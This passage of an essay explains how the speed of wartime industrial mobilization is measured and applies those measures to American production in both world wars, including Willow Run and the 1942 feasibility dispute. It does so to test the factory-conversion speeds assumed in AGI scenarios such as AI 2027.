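# Measuring how fast economies mobilize for war, and testing the speeds assumed in AGI scenarios

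## How mobilization speed is measured

Economic mobilization is the shift of a country's labour, plant and materials from civilian use to military or other purposes set by the state. It covers more than calling up soldiers, though armies and factories compete for the same people. The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) defines industrial mobilization as transforming industry from its peacetime activity to the military programme, and includes materials, labour, capital and productive facilities. Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, also counts the health, education and skill of a country's workforce, and its scientific knowledge, among its resources.

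The speed of a country's mobilization is usually given as a length of time, such as a year. That figure is meaningful only if we know which two events mark the start and end of the period.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Between a government's first wish for weapons and a steady flow of them lie at least six events that a historian can date.

1. The decision. A leader or cabinet orders a programme or sets a target.
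2. The vote of money. A legislature authorizes the spending.
3. The contract. The government binds itself to pay, and a firm binds itself to deliver.
4. Plant ready. The firm has finished a new factory, or has retooled an old one, which means refitting it to make a different product.
5. The first unit. The production line turns out its first finished article. A prototype that engineers built by hand does not count.
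6. The peak rate. Monthly output reaches its highest level.

The order of the stages can vary, since a firm that trusts the government may begin work before it has a contract. How long the fourth stage takes depends heavily on the product. In *Arsenal in Transition*, a study of wartime car makers, Chad Wanek (2026) calls repurposing civilian capacity for military use industrial conversion. He separates goods that need entirely new plants, such as munitions, from goods that converted plants can mostly handle, such as military trucks. Tanks, aircraft and warships need a mixture of new and converted plants. The lag measured for trucks is therefore poor evidence of how long the lag for shells would be.

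Peak output is an awkward endpoint for measuring mobilization speed because nobody can identify it until output has stopped rising, which may happen only because the army has enough and the government cuts its orders. The date when output reached half its peak rate is often a better marker of when production became substantial, though it too can only be identified afterwards. *World War II* (Harrison 2019), a set of lecture slides, plots each country's war production as a percentage of its own peak. This makes timing easy to compare but hides differences in how much countries produced, since a country that made a tenth as much as its neighbour still reaches 100 per cent.

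Specialists can time the same contract differently. DSCA defines procurement lead time for American officials as the time from the start of procurement action to the arrival of the production model in the supply system, including an administrative part and a production part. *Why Does GDP Move Before G?* (2022), a study of how American defence production enters the national accounts, measures a contract's duration from its award to full delivery. The official measure therefore includes paperwork before the award, while the study's measure continues until the last item on the order has arrived, and neither starts at the political decision.

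### Four measures

The first measure is the decision-to-output lag, which is the time from a dated decision to a stated level of production, such as the first unit, half the peak rate or the peak rate. It shows how long an army had to wait, but not how much it then received.

A munitions output index combines the volume of many different weapons into one number. Statisticians multiply the quantity of each weapon by a fixed price or cost, add up the results, and divide by the same sum for a base period, the month or year set equal to 100. Using fixed prices removes the effect of inflation and allows rifles and bombers to be added together. The index shows how much the volume of output has risen since the base period, but not whether the army needed the weapons produced.

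The war share is military spending as a percentage of national income or GDP. It measures how much of its income a country commits to war, but not what the money buys. *Sources and methods*, the guide to the spending database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes spending as an input measure with no direct relation to military capability, and the share of GDP as a rough indicator of the burden on the economy. SIPRI counts pay, pensions, bases and research as well as equipment, so a government that doubles its army can raise its war share without buying more equipment. Spending is also a flow, so a year's figure leaves out the equipment a country already owns, as SIPRI points out in a comment on spending targets. Harrison observes that even a high percentage of a small quantity is small, so the size of the economy still limits what a country can spend on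 war.

The war share can be measured at current or constant prices. The current-price share, which SIPRI uses, divides the state's military spending in a given year by the whole economy's income that year. The constant-price share values both figures at the prices of one chosen year, usually a peacetime one. Harrison treats the current-price share as a measure of a country's willingness to sacrifice other uses of its resources, and the constant-price share as a measure of how the relative volumes of those uses change. The two shares diverge when weapons become cheaper relative to food and other civilian goods. If the state then buys more weapons with the same share of income, only the constant-price share rises.

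The war share measures effort, and the output index measures results. Effort can rise before results do, as when a state spends heavily on factories that have not yet produced anything. Results can also grow faster than effort. If an economy grows by half while its constant-price war share stays the same, the volume of resources going to the military also grows by half.

The war share can lag even as a measure of effort. Firms start work when they win a contract, but the American national accounts record the government's purchase only at delivery, as *Why Does GDP Move Before G?* explains. Until then, the unfinished goods count as business inventories. A few very large, very long contracts make up most American procurement spending, so the delay affects total recorded spending.

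Capacity is the most that an economy or a plant could produce in a period, given its labour, equipment and materials. It doesn't measure how long output would take to reach that level. Estimates of capacity also depend on the working conditions assumed. In its survey of American manufacturing for 2005, the Census Bureau asked plants for two figures. "Full production" was the maximum under normal operating conditions, and "national emergency production" was the most a plant could expect to sustain for a year or more in a national emergency. Makers of leather goods were running at 65 per cent of full production but only 42 per cent of emergency production, which implies that they thought they could exceed their normal maximum by about half. The figures for makers of petroleum and coal products were 76 and 73 per cent, which implies that they thought they could barely exceed theirs, presumably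 because refineries already run day and night.

The survey is now quarterly. According to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*, it covers roughly 7,500 establishments, and the Department of Defense uses it to assess whether industry could meet demand in an emergency. Plants may send careful estimates when they don't have the figures in their records, and a plant with several products bases its capacity figures on the most expensive one. An emergency capacity figure is therefore a manager's judgement about conditions that the plant may never have faced.

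### From output to growth rates

Two formulas turn output figures into speeds. The annual multiplier, g, is one year's output divided by the previous year's:

g = Q1 / Q0

If growth is steady, output after t months is Q0 × g^(t/12). Setting this equal to twice Q0 and solving for t gives the doubling time, the time that output takes to double at that rate:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

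Here ln is the natural logarithm. A multiplier of 2 means a doubling time of 12 months, a multiplier of 4 means 6 months, and a multiplier of 8 means 4 months. A multiplier of 1.5, which would be an excellent year for most industries, means about 20.5 months.

The formula assumes steady growth, but mobilization is rarely steady. It also needs a reasonable figure for first-year output. If that output is zero, the multiplier is undefined, and if it is only a few units, the multiplier is enormous and isn't very informative about the factory.

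### One invented factory, read four ways

Suppose a tractor factory in a small country switches to making armoured cars. The cabinet makes the decision on 1 October, parliament votes the money on 1 November, and the ministry signs the contract on 1 January of year 1. Retooling takes eight months. The factory starts producing 100 cars a month in September, then doubles its rate every four months until January of year 3, when it levels off at 1,600 a month.

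The country's income is a constant $100 million a month. The state's only military spending is $4 million a month for the retooling and then $20,000 for each car. The manager puts the retooled plant's emergency capacity at 1,600 cars a month and its full production under normal conditions at 800.

| Period | Months from decision to start of period | Cars per month | Output index (January–April of year 2 = 100) | War share, % | Emergency capacity in use, % |
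|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–August, year 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| September–December, year 1 | 11 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 6 |
| January–April, year 2 | 15 | 200 | 100 | 4 | 12.5 |
| May–August, year 2 | 19 | 400 | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| September–December, year 2 | 23 | 800 | 400 | 16 | 50 |
| From January, year 3 | 27 | 1,600 | 800 | 32 | 100 |

The length of the lag depends on where the measurement starts and ends. The factory needed eight months from contract to first car, or eleven from the decision. It reached half its peak rate 23 months after the decision and its peak rate after 27. The lead time was ten months by DSCA's definition, if procurement action began with the vote of money. The contract lasted 36 months by the definition in *Why Does GDP Move Before G?*, if the contract covered every car up to the end of year 3. One could also say the factory took a year, counting from the day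 the plant was ready to the day it reached half its peak rate.

The output index rises to 800 in the table only because of the base period used. It would rise to 1,600 with September to December of year 1 as the base, and to 400 with May to August of year 2. An earlier base makes the increase look larger, so someone who wants to praise the minister in charge has a reason to choose one.

Annual totals also distort the growth rate. The factory made 400 cars in year 1, 5,600 in year 2 and 19,200 in year 3. The first multiplier is therefore 14, which the formula converts into a doubling time of 3.2 months. The factory never grew that fast, but the multiplier is inflated because year 1 contains only four months of production. The next multiplier is 3.4, which gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, although monthly output did not grow after January of year 3. Comparing monthly output in December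 of year 1 and December of year 2 gives a multiplier of 8 and the correct doubling time of four months.

The result also depends on when the year starts. If the statistician counts from July to June, the first multiplier is 6.8 and the doubling time is 4.3 months. Real data have the same problem, because SIPRI reports American spending by financial year and every other country's by calendar year. When SIPRI has to convert financial years to calendar years, it assumes that money is spent at an even rate, which would blur a sudden rise.

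The war share is 4 per cent while the factory makes nothing, and it falls to 2 per cent in the month when the first cars appear. If the firm had carried the cost of retooling until delivery, the share would have been zero for those eight months, even though the workforce was just as busy. If mass production then halves the price of a car to $10,000 in January of year 3, the state's $16 million a month buys twice as many cars. The war share stays at 16 per cent when measured at current prices, but would rise at constant prices.

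In the autumn of year 2, the plant makes 800 armoured cars a month, so it is full if capacity means its normal maximum and half idle if capacity means its emergency maximum. Its capacity is even less certain on the day of the contract. It is zero if we count only the tools already in the building and 1,600 cars a month if we include the tools on order, but the second figure doesn't show when the plant could reach that rate.

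### Why the question has come up now

In some scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, states convert their industry within months in the late 2020s. In AI 2027, one of the most detailed, factories directed by superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. AI 2027 cites the conversion of car factories to planes and tanks in the Second World War as a precedent, and describes a similar but faster conversion. Comparing their speeds requires defining when a conversion starts and finishes, and the wartime record, especially the American one of the 1940s, can supply dates for both. This history is evidence about how quickly factories could respond if such AI existed, not about whether it will exist by then.

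## The United States in 1917 and 1940: months from decision to output

The United States mobilized its industry for war twice in a generation, and official statisticians recorded the results both times. In the First World War, the country was at war for nineteen months, from its declaration on 6 April 1917 to the armistice on 11 November 1918, and at the end its artillery was still firing almost entirely French shells. In the Second, American munitions output grew 28-fold in four years. The second mobilization was far larger, but it also began well before the country was at war, which explains much of the apparent difference in speed.

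### Nineteen months in 1917 and 1918

Leonard Ayres's *The War with Germany* (1919), the War Department's official statistical summary, gives dates and quantities for each weapon. The army already had nearly 600,000 Springfield rifles, and the first divisions to reach France carried them. Manufacturers could not raise Springfield output much above 1,000 a day, but several American plants were just finishing large orders for the Enfield, a British rifle. The army redesigned the Enfield to fire American ammunition, the plants switched to the new model, and the first ones appeared in August 1917, four months after the declaration of war. By the armistice the plants had made nearly 2.3 million. Those four months were the time needed to switch between two very similar rifles in factories that already had the machinery.

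Machine guns took longer. The army chose two Browning designs after trials in May 1917, and factories completed the first light Browning in February 1918 and the first heavy one in April, ten and twelve months after the declaration of war. Soldiers did not fire either in battle until September, seventeen months after the declaration. General Pershing, the American commander in France, had deliberately prolonged the delay because he wanted enough Brownings for several divisions before the Germans could capture and copy one.

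The army had 55 serviceable aircraft in April 1917, and its scientific advisers judged 51 of them obsolete. American engineers redesigned a British observation plane and bomber, the De Havilland-4, around an American engine. The redesigned plane first flew at the front on 10 August 1918, sixteen months after the declaration of war.

Artillery took even longer. In June 1917 the government decided to buy French and British guns for the first divisions while it prepared American plants to make the same calibres. Ayres thought artillery and its ammunition were the hardest equipment to improvise because making them "involved irreducible periods of time". After nineteen months of war, hardly any of what those plants made had reached a battle.

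| American-made weapon | Output | Amount that reached the front |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery pieces | 1,642 by the armistice | 130 used in battle, out of 2,251 on the firing line |
| Artillery shells | Over 20 million by the end of 1918 | 8,400 fired in battle |
| De Havilland-4 aircraft | 3,227 by the armistice | 667 sent to the combat zone |
| Light Browning guns | 69,960 by the end of 1918 | 4,608 used at the front |

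Part of the gap was due to distance. When the war ended, 1,342 of the De Havillands were still in the United States, and another 1,218 had been shipped but not sent on to the combat zone. The rest was due to timing, because output was still rising steeply. Factories were making over 1,100 De Havillands a month at the armistice, so the wartime total equaled about three months of production at that rate. Shell production passed two million rounds a month in August and three million in October.

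The planners had also been aiming for a campaign in 1919, and on 4 October 1918 Marshal Foch, the Allied commander, was still arranging American shipments for it. American factories had built only 64 light tanks by the armistice but had completed 778 by the end of March 1919. The programme looks like a failure if the count stops in November 1918, but it might have looked like a success six months later.

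Even the count of finished guns is a poor measure of the work done. Planners did not learn to match the supply of one component to another until about the end of the war, so hundreds of guns were left unfinished for lack of a single part. These guns were completed when the parts arrived, so monthly totals after the armistice were as high as those before October, although Ayres says the factories were doing much less work.

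According to Ayres, keeping the planned army of 42 divisions supplied would have taken about 100 field guns a month, but equipping it within a reasonable time would have taken 300 or 400. A country that starts without stocks therefore has to build three or four times the capacity it will need later, and its output is likely to fall once the army has its first set of equipment.

Ayres compares American war production in the country's first 20 months at war with Britain's in its first 20 months. Britain had made more light artillery, while the United States had made more heavy artillery and more shells. But American plants were already filling British and French orders when the United States entered the war, so the two countries had not had the same amount of time to prepare 20 months after declaring war.

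### Goldsmith's table of combat munitions

The best-known figures for the Second World War give each country's yearly volume of combat munitions in billions of dollars. They come from a 1946 publication by Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the War Production Board, the agency that directed American war industry. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints them.

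| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–9 (yearly average) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1940 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1942 | 20 | 1 | 9 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 1943 | 38 | 1.5 | 11 | 14 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 1944 | 42 | 1.5 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 6 |

Goldsmith valued every country's weapons, in every year, at American munitions prices of 1944, so the table is an index of munitions output expressed in dollars. Using common prices also removes national differences in the cost of weapons relative to soldiers' pay. Harrison points out that these differences were large in the Soviet case. The table puts the American share of Allied combat munitions in 1944 at 60 per cent, a common estimate that also appears in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman,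 Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt.

Using 1944 prices probably makes American growth look slower than using 1940 prices would. Aircraft became much cheaper to make during the war (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*), and they were among the products whose output rose most. Each aircraft counts for less at 1944 prices, so the increase in their number adds less to the total.

The American column gives these growth rates:

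| Year | Output, $ billion | Increase on previous year, $ billion | Annual multiplier | Doubling time, months | Output as % of 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.5 | – | – | – | 4 |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 11 |
| 1942 | 20 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 48 |
| 1943 | 38 | 18 | 1.9 | 13.0 | 90 |
| 1944 | 42 | 4 | 1.1 | 83 | 100 |

Output grew by the largest multiple in 1942, when it reached 4.4 times its 1941 level, with a doubling time of about 5.6 months. Goldsmith's figures are rounded, and if the true values were $4.25 to $4.75 billion for 1941 and $19.5 to $20.5 billion for 1942, the doubling time was between 5.3 and 5.9 months. The largest absolute increase came in 1943, when output rose by $18 billion, although that year's multiple was less than half that of 1942. From 1940 to 1944, the average doubling time was ten months.

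The United States was the only country in the table to more than double its output in any year after 1940 for which a multiplier exists. It could do so partly because it started so low, making a quarter as much as Germany and less than half as much as Britain in 1940. Tank production is an extreme case. According to Gropman, American factories built 35 tanks between 1918 and 1933, 309 in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943. The 95-fold increase from 1940 to 1943 is so large mainly because the Americans made so few tanks in 1940.

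The row for 1935–9 can also mislead, because it gives an average centred on 1937. American output in 1940 was five times that average, which looks like the fastest growth of all, but a fivefold rise over three years is an annual multiplier of only 1.7.

Growth rates also depend on the unit, even for a single kind of weapon. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, measures American aircraft production in 1940 and 1944 in several ways. Between those years, the number of military aircraft produced rose 16-fold, the horsepower of their engines 27-fold, their value 30-fold and their weight 45-fold. The doubling time is 12 months by number and under 9 months by weight. Both rates are correct, and they differ because the average aircraft of 1944 weighed almost three times as much as that of 1940. Because the aircraft kept changing, neither rate is much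 use for measuring how fast factories could increase production of the same model.

### Three possible starting dates

Any of three events could serve as the start of American mobilization for the Second World War. On 16 May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. The Lend-Lease Act became law on 11 March 1941, when Britain was running out of money to buy weapons. It allowed the government to supply them to countries whose defence it considered vital to that of the United States. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

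Measuring the period also requires an end date. If each of Goldsmith's yearly totals is the rate of output in the middle of that year, and output rose in a straight line between mid-years, production reached half its 1944 level in late July 1942 and 90 per cent of it in late June 1943. Gropman dates the peak to late 1943 and early 1944, or roughly November to February. The following comparison estimates output on the starting dates in a similar way, but assumes steady percentage growth between mid-years.

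| Start | Output at start, % of 1944 level | Rise from start to 1944 | Months to half the 1944 level | Months to 90% | Months to monthly peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for 50,000 aircraft, May 1940 | 4 | 28-fold | 26 | 37 | 42–45 |
| Lend-Lease, March 1941 | 8 | 13-fold | 16 | 28 | 32–35 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 21 | 5-fold | 7 | 19 | 23–26 |

The United States took about two years to reach peak output, or more than three and a half, depending on the starting date. The two-year figure needs the caveat that, at the start, the country was already producing at a fifth of its 1944 rate and had many of the necessary factories built or under construction.

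The United States had been mobilizing for a year and a half when it declared war in December 1941. Prewar planners would have dated the start to Pearl Harbor, because their plans treated "M-Day", the first day of mobilization, as the same thing as a declaration of war. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* reports that they found it inconceivable that the country would start mobilizing before a war broke out.

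The starting date also changes the comparison with the First World War. May 1940, when the call for 50,000 aircraft was made, is a closer parallel to April 1917 than Pearl Harbor is, because both dates were near the beginning of large-scale American rearmament. Nineteen months after the declaration of war in April 1917, American guns and shells had barely reached the front. In December 1941, nineteen months after the call for aircraft, munitions output was about a fifth of its 1944 level. Starting from Pearl Harbor makes the improvement since 1917 look much larger, because output had reached 90 per cent of its 1944 level nineteen months after the attack.

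May 1940 is also the best starting date for judging a scenario in which a government decides to convert its industry and then waits for the results. Contract negotiations caused some of the wait after that date. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, records that seven weeks after Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 aircraft. Manufacturers were holding out for better terms on profits and taxes, which Congress granted in early October. Counting from October instead of May would shorten the lag to peak output by about five months.

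### Foreign orders, new plant and idle labour

Even May 1940 is too late a starting date for measuring aircraft mobilization, because foreign orders came earlier. Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American aircraft between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and thousands more over the next year. By late July 1940 Britain, which had taken over the French orders, was waiting for 8,275 aircraft and 21,485 engines.

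British and French orders paid for factories as well as aircraft. By February 1941 the two countries had committed $123 million to expand American aircraft plants and speed up production, $72 million of it before July 1940. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the US government's own programme began in June 1940. Engines were the most likely bottleneck, so this mattered more than the sums suggest. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that the expansion financed by Britain and France brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year. This historian's judgement is hard to test, but it implies that without this earlier expansion, the industry might have needed well over four years from May 1940 to reach its peak.

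Most of the new plant still came later. The floor space of airframe, engine and propeller factories grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 13 million a year later and 25 million at the start of 1941. By 1943, according to Gropman, it had passed 167 million. Across all industries, spending on factory construction was about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, and it declined after the third quarter of that year. Munitions output peaked about 15 to 18 months after construction did. A country can therefore wait more than a year for full production after finishing most of its building, while firms install machines, train workers and get production lines running properly.

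Munitions output could grow so quickly partly because the industries supplying the materials didn't have to grow nearly as fast. Federal Reserve indices reproduced by Losman and colleagues show that steel output rose by only 54 per cent between 1940 and 1943, while Goldsmith's figure for munitions rose 25-fold. The United States already had an enormous steel industry and could change what it supplied. Aluminium output had to rise more, by about four and a half times, because aircraft needed far more of it than the civilian economy had been using.

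The country also had millions of people out of work, with unemployment still about 17 per cent at the end of the 1930s. Gropman gives 8.12 million unemployed in 1940 and 670,000 in 1944. At the end of 1941, after a year and a half of rearmament, 5 million were still unemployed. Manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million in 1944, as factories hired the unemployed and women who had not previously had paid jobs.

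How much of the war effort came from this slack depends on how much the economy grew, and the sources disagree. Gropman says real gross national product rose by 52 per cent between 1939 and 1944, but the table in Losman and colleagues, which uses 1982 prices, shows a rise of 93 per cent. The choice of price base probably explains much of the gap. War took about 40 per cent of national output by 1944, so growth alone was enough to cover the whole increase in war production if the higher figure is right, and nearly nine-tenths of it if the lower one is. On either estimate, American civilians gave up little, and their total consumption rose.

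A fully employed economy would have had a harder choice. Harrison describes the Soviet economy of the late 1930s as already short of labour and materials, so faster rearmament had to take resources from civilian use, especially household consumption. The slack also explains why Gropman refuses to call American production a miracle. Total industrial output rose by 45 per cent from 1941 to 1944, compared with 38 per cent in the peacetime recovery from 1921 to 1924. The economy had grown almost as fast before, but it had never changed products so quickly.

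Workers also became more productive as factories moved from building aircraft by hand to assembly lines. Average output per employee rose about 2.6-fold, from 1.05 pounds of airframe per working day in July 1941 to 2.70 pounds three years later. *The Production Record* estimates that the aircraft workforce grew perhaps 16-fold between 1940 and 1944. Multiplying these increases gives about 41-fold growth, close to the 45-fold rise in the weight of aircraft produced. By these figures, the workforce grew more than its productivity did, but *The Production Record* still considers new production techniques the most important factor. Assembly lines made much of the hiring possible because they could use unskilled people who probably could not have learned the older craft in time.

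Managers were harder to find. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. According to one study quoted in *The Production Record*, one of the main limits on the speed of expansion was the time these companies needed to enlarge their management and turn it into a working organization. If AI could do the work of experienced managers and engineers, this is the part of the American delay it could most plausibly shorten, and it would have less effect on the time needed to pour concrete or cut metal.

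### The bomber plant at Willow Run

Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to make aircraft the way Detroit made cars. Ford built the plant to produce the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber, and promised one every hour. It was a new factory on open land, not a converted car plant.

Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, five weeks after receiving its first contract, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. The B-24 bomber had 1,225,000 parts, which took more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies to make, as many as eight or nine changes of car model would need. A local history by Don Sherman dates the start of production to November 1941, seven months after the ground-breaking, but this must mean parts, since complete bombers came later. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* says that Ford's first B-24 left the line within 14 months of the ground-breaking,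 which puts it no later than June 1942.

Reaching the promised rate took almost two more years. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, dates this to April 1944, when the plant produced 453 aircraft in 468 working hours. A caption in the museum's collection gives March instead. The lag from ground-breaking to the promised rate was therefore 35 or 36 months. The first aircraft took at most 14 months, so more than half of the lag came after it.

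Design changes caused much of the delay. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, because every alteration meant new tooling, but the army issued eight sets of changes between September 1940 and December 1941 and kept making them after the plant opened. *The Production Record* notes that Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers, despite its resources, and needed more help from them than it had expected. A plant designed for a very high rate of output can be slower to start than one using older methods, because it needs so much special tooling before it can make anything.

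The famous rate of one bomber an hour applies only to the hours when the plant was working. Averaged over all 720 hours of April 1944, the rate was one every 95 minutes. The plant's wartime total of 8,685 bombers includes 1,893 kits, each with about 80 per cent of the parts for an aircraft, which Ford sent to other companies for assembly.

In September 1944 Ford was planning to raise Willow Run's output to 650 aircraft a month. The government then cut its B-24 orders sharply because it wanted the newer B-29 for the war against Japan. Willow Run's output peaked when the air force had enough B-24s, so we cannot infer from its production record how fast the plant could have built them.

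## The American dispute of 1942 over how much could be produced

In early 1942 the American government needed to estimate how much its economy could produce, because the armed services were setting targets that nobody had checked against the country's resources. Three economists at the War Production Board estimated the maximum. The Army's chief supply officer rejected their analysis, and the dispute lasted until November.

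Robert Nathan chaired the Board's Planning Committee. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting who later won a Nobel prize, did much of the analysis, and Stacy May ran the Board's statistics. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record their reasoning almost week by week.

### From national income to a ceiling

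Nathan used "national income" to mean everything the economy could produce in a year, for civilians and the military together. This total limited war production, however much money Congress voted. In February 1942 he presented a forecast of national income of $105–110 billion for 1942 and about $125 billion for 1943.

Kuznets then subtracted what civilians needed. According to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a history of the dispute, he allowed for consumption, investment and distribution costs, and generally chose assumptions that left more for the military. Soldiers' pay and food would take another $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943. That left $40 billion for munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. These figures imply that civilians would have had about $60 billion of output in the first year and $55 billion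 in the second.

The ceiling was already ambitious. Under it, about 44 per cent of the 1942 forecast would go to the war, including pay and food. Kuznets thought Germany was devoting about 40 per cent of its current output to war production. He believed the usual figure of 70 per cent did not account for how much Germany was taking from existing stocks, including those of conquered countries.

Fred Searls, another member of the committee, objected that money only permits production, and that results depend on contracts, materials, plant and tools. Nathan agreed that dollars were an imperfect measure but knew of no other unit that could cover the whole programme. Kuznets wanted to set the overall limit first and then compare particular weapons with particular resources.

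His report of March 1942 made that comparison and found that the services' programme would run short of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder in 1942, and of copper and zinc as well in 1943. Steel and aluminium would also be very short in 1943 after essential civilian needs were met. Makers of some types of machine tool would need more than two years to supply the number required in 1942. The programme also needed more workers than the country had.

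The check on plant was the weakest part. Searls thought it practically impossible to work out how much war production depended on machine tools of a given type and age, because specifications changed and manufacturers found ways around shortages.

The economists also compared the targets with the current rate of spending. In early 1942 the country was spending $2.5 billion a month on the war, including pay. On the same basis, the services' programme for the year came to $75 billion, an average of $6.25 billion a month. To reach that average from a start of $2.5 billion, monthly spending would have had to rise to about $10 billion by December, an annual rate of $120 billion and almost the whole national income forecast for 1943. Kuznets and May thought $6 billion a month by December was attainable.

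### Targets, ceilings and output

The munitions planned for 1942 grew from $35 billion in December 1941, safely below the ceiling, to $62 billion by mid-March. The programme for 1943 was $110 billion, which would have left civilians about $5 billion once soldiers had been paid and fed.

On 16 March the committee recommended cutting the 1942 programme to about $40 billion and halting contracts for new plant. May's draft spared aircraft and merchant ships but cut Army weapons and ammunition by two-fifths. The services made some cuts that spring, but by October their plans for 1943, including work left over from 1942, still came to $97 billion. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime administration, gives the total as $115 billion, perhaps because it counts other kinds of spending.

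Kuznets now proposed a limit of $75 billion. On 13 October the Board resolved that the country could not achieve the full programme, and its chairman, Donald Nelson, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff which parts to postpone until 1944. In late November the Chiefs accepted a programme of about $80 billion.

| Munitions and war construction, $ billion | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Services' programme, March 1942 | 62 | 110 |
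| Economists' ceiling, March 1942 | 40 | 60 |
| Services' programme, October 1942 | – | 97 |
| Economists' ceiling, October 1942 | – | 75 |
| Compromise, November 1942 | – | 80 |
| Actual output | about 44 | roughly 60–74 |

The output figure for 1942 comes from *Full Tide of War*, which puts production 10 per cent above the ceiling. The range for 1943 is an estimate. Factories delivered a little over $30 billion of finished munitions in 1942, so construction accounted for at most $14 billion of that year's total. In 1943 they delivered just under $60 billion. If construction was no higher than in 1942, total output in 1943 was at most about $74 billion.

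The March programme for 1942 was therefore about 40 per cent above actual output, while the ceiling was 9 per cent below it. For 1943, the March programme was at least 49 per cent too high, the October programme at least 31 per cent, the compromise at least 8 per cent, and the October ceiling between 1 and 25 per cent.

### How a high target can lower output

Suppose a country has 200 tons of steel, and a gun needs one ton for its barrel and one for its carriage. The country can make 100 guns. If the army orders 150, and barrels are easier to make, manufacturers may make 120 barrels before the shortage becomes obvious. The remaining 80 tons are enough for 80 carriages, so the army gets 80 guns and 40 useless barrels. If someone has also used 20 tons to start building another gun factory, the army gets only 60 guns.

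In 1942, the Planning Committee found that production was well ahead of schedule for easy items and well behind for the harder items needed with them. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. By October 1941, merchant shipyards had received enough steel by weight for 55 more ships than they had completed by April 1942, but much of it was in the wrong sizes or had arrived in the wrong order.

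High annual targets also encouraged the services to build too many factories. Nathan pointed out that if output is very low at the start of the year, meeting the annual total requires an enormous rate by December, and the factories built to reach that rate may be surplus the next year. Searls complained of projects that could not be finished until 1944 or 1945. In September the two men agreed that unnecessary construction was the most significant waste of economic resources. Converting existing plants used much less material. Oil refineries, for example, could be adapted to make war products with under 15 per cent of the scarce materials needed for comparable new plants.

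The shortages made requests less reliable. According to HistoryNet, purchasing agencies often signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, while manufacturers exaggerated their needs to get a larger share. During the summer and autumn, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because they had run out of materials. The stoppages did harm, but nobody measured how much output the country lost.

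### Somervell's objections

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who commanded the Army's Services of Supply, received a later version of Kuznets's analysis in September. He agreed that production needed better scheduling but rejected almost everything else. He called the data unreliable and thought the differences between Kuznets's estimates were too small to justify changing all the goals. He preferred to trust the President, Nelson and officers who knew something about production, and recommended that the report be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men".

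His complaint about the data had some merit. Nathan had called the March figures rough approximations, and he distinguished output that was feasible immediately from output that would take an all-out effort or ideal conditions, a range that a single ceiling does not show. But the economists were not timid about production. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys*, a profile of the new committee, called Nathan an "all-out expansionist".

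Nathan replied that Somervell had missed how important it was to keep the programme feasible and to give one senior body the authority to set balanced goals. The Board accepted that high goals could encourage effort, but thought impossible ones threw production out of balance.

Somervell then weakened his own case by admitting that the 1942 goals would probably be met about three months late. Thomas Blaisdell, the committee's third member, said that scheduling production around this delay would mean recognizing that the goals were too high. If a year's programme takes 15 months, only 80 per cent of it is finished in the first 12. Eighty per cent of the $97 billion planned for 1943 is about $78 billion, close to Kuznets's limit. Kuznets was happy to present the cut as a three-month delay, since he expected less opposition and equally good results.

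Somervell also objected that the Army would have to recalculate its whole supply programme. He had good reason to worry about which programmes would be cut. Kuznets calculated that aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion of the $75 billion. If the government didn't cut those, everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion, and much of that was equipment for the ground army. The committee recommended a smaller ground army, partly because there were too few ships to carry several million soldiers abroad and supply them.

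The dispute affected strategy as well as production. According to the Hoover Institution review, the economists' findings meant postponing the main invasion of Europe from 1943 to at least 1944. The services had wanted forces of 14 million, which peaked at 12 million. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II (2001)* treats the outcome of the dispute as one of the key decisions behind their size.

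### How far the results support the method

The method gave the right answer to the biggest question, because the $110 billion programme for 1943 was impossible on any reasonable assumptions. Even if national income had been 10 per cent higher than forecast, the programme would have left civilians with less than a third of what the economists allowed them.

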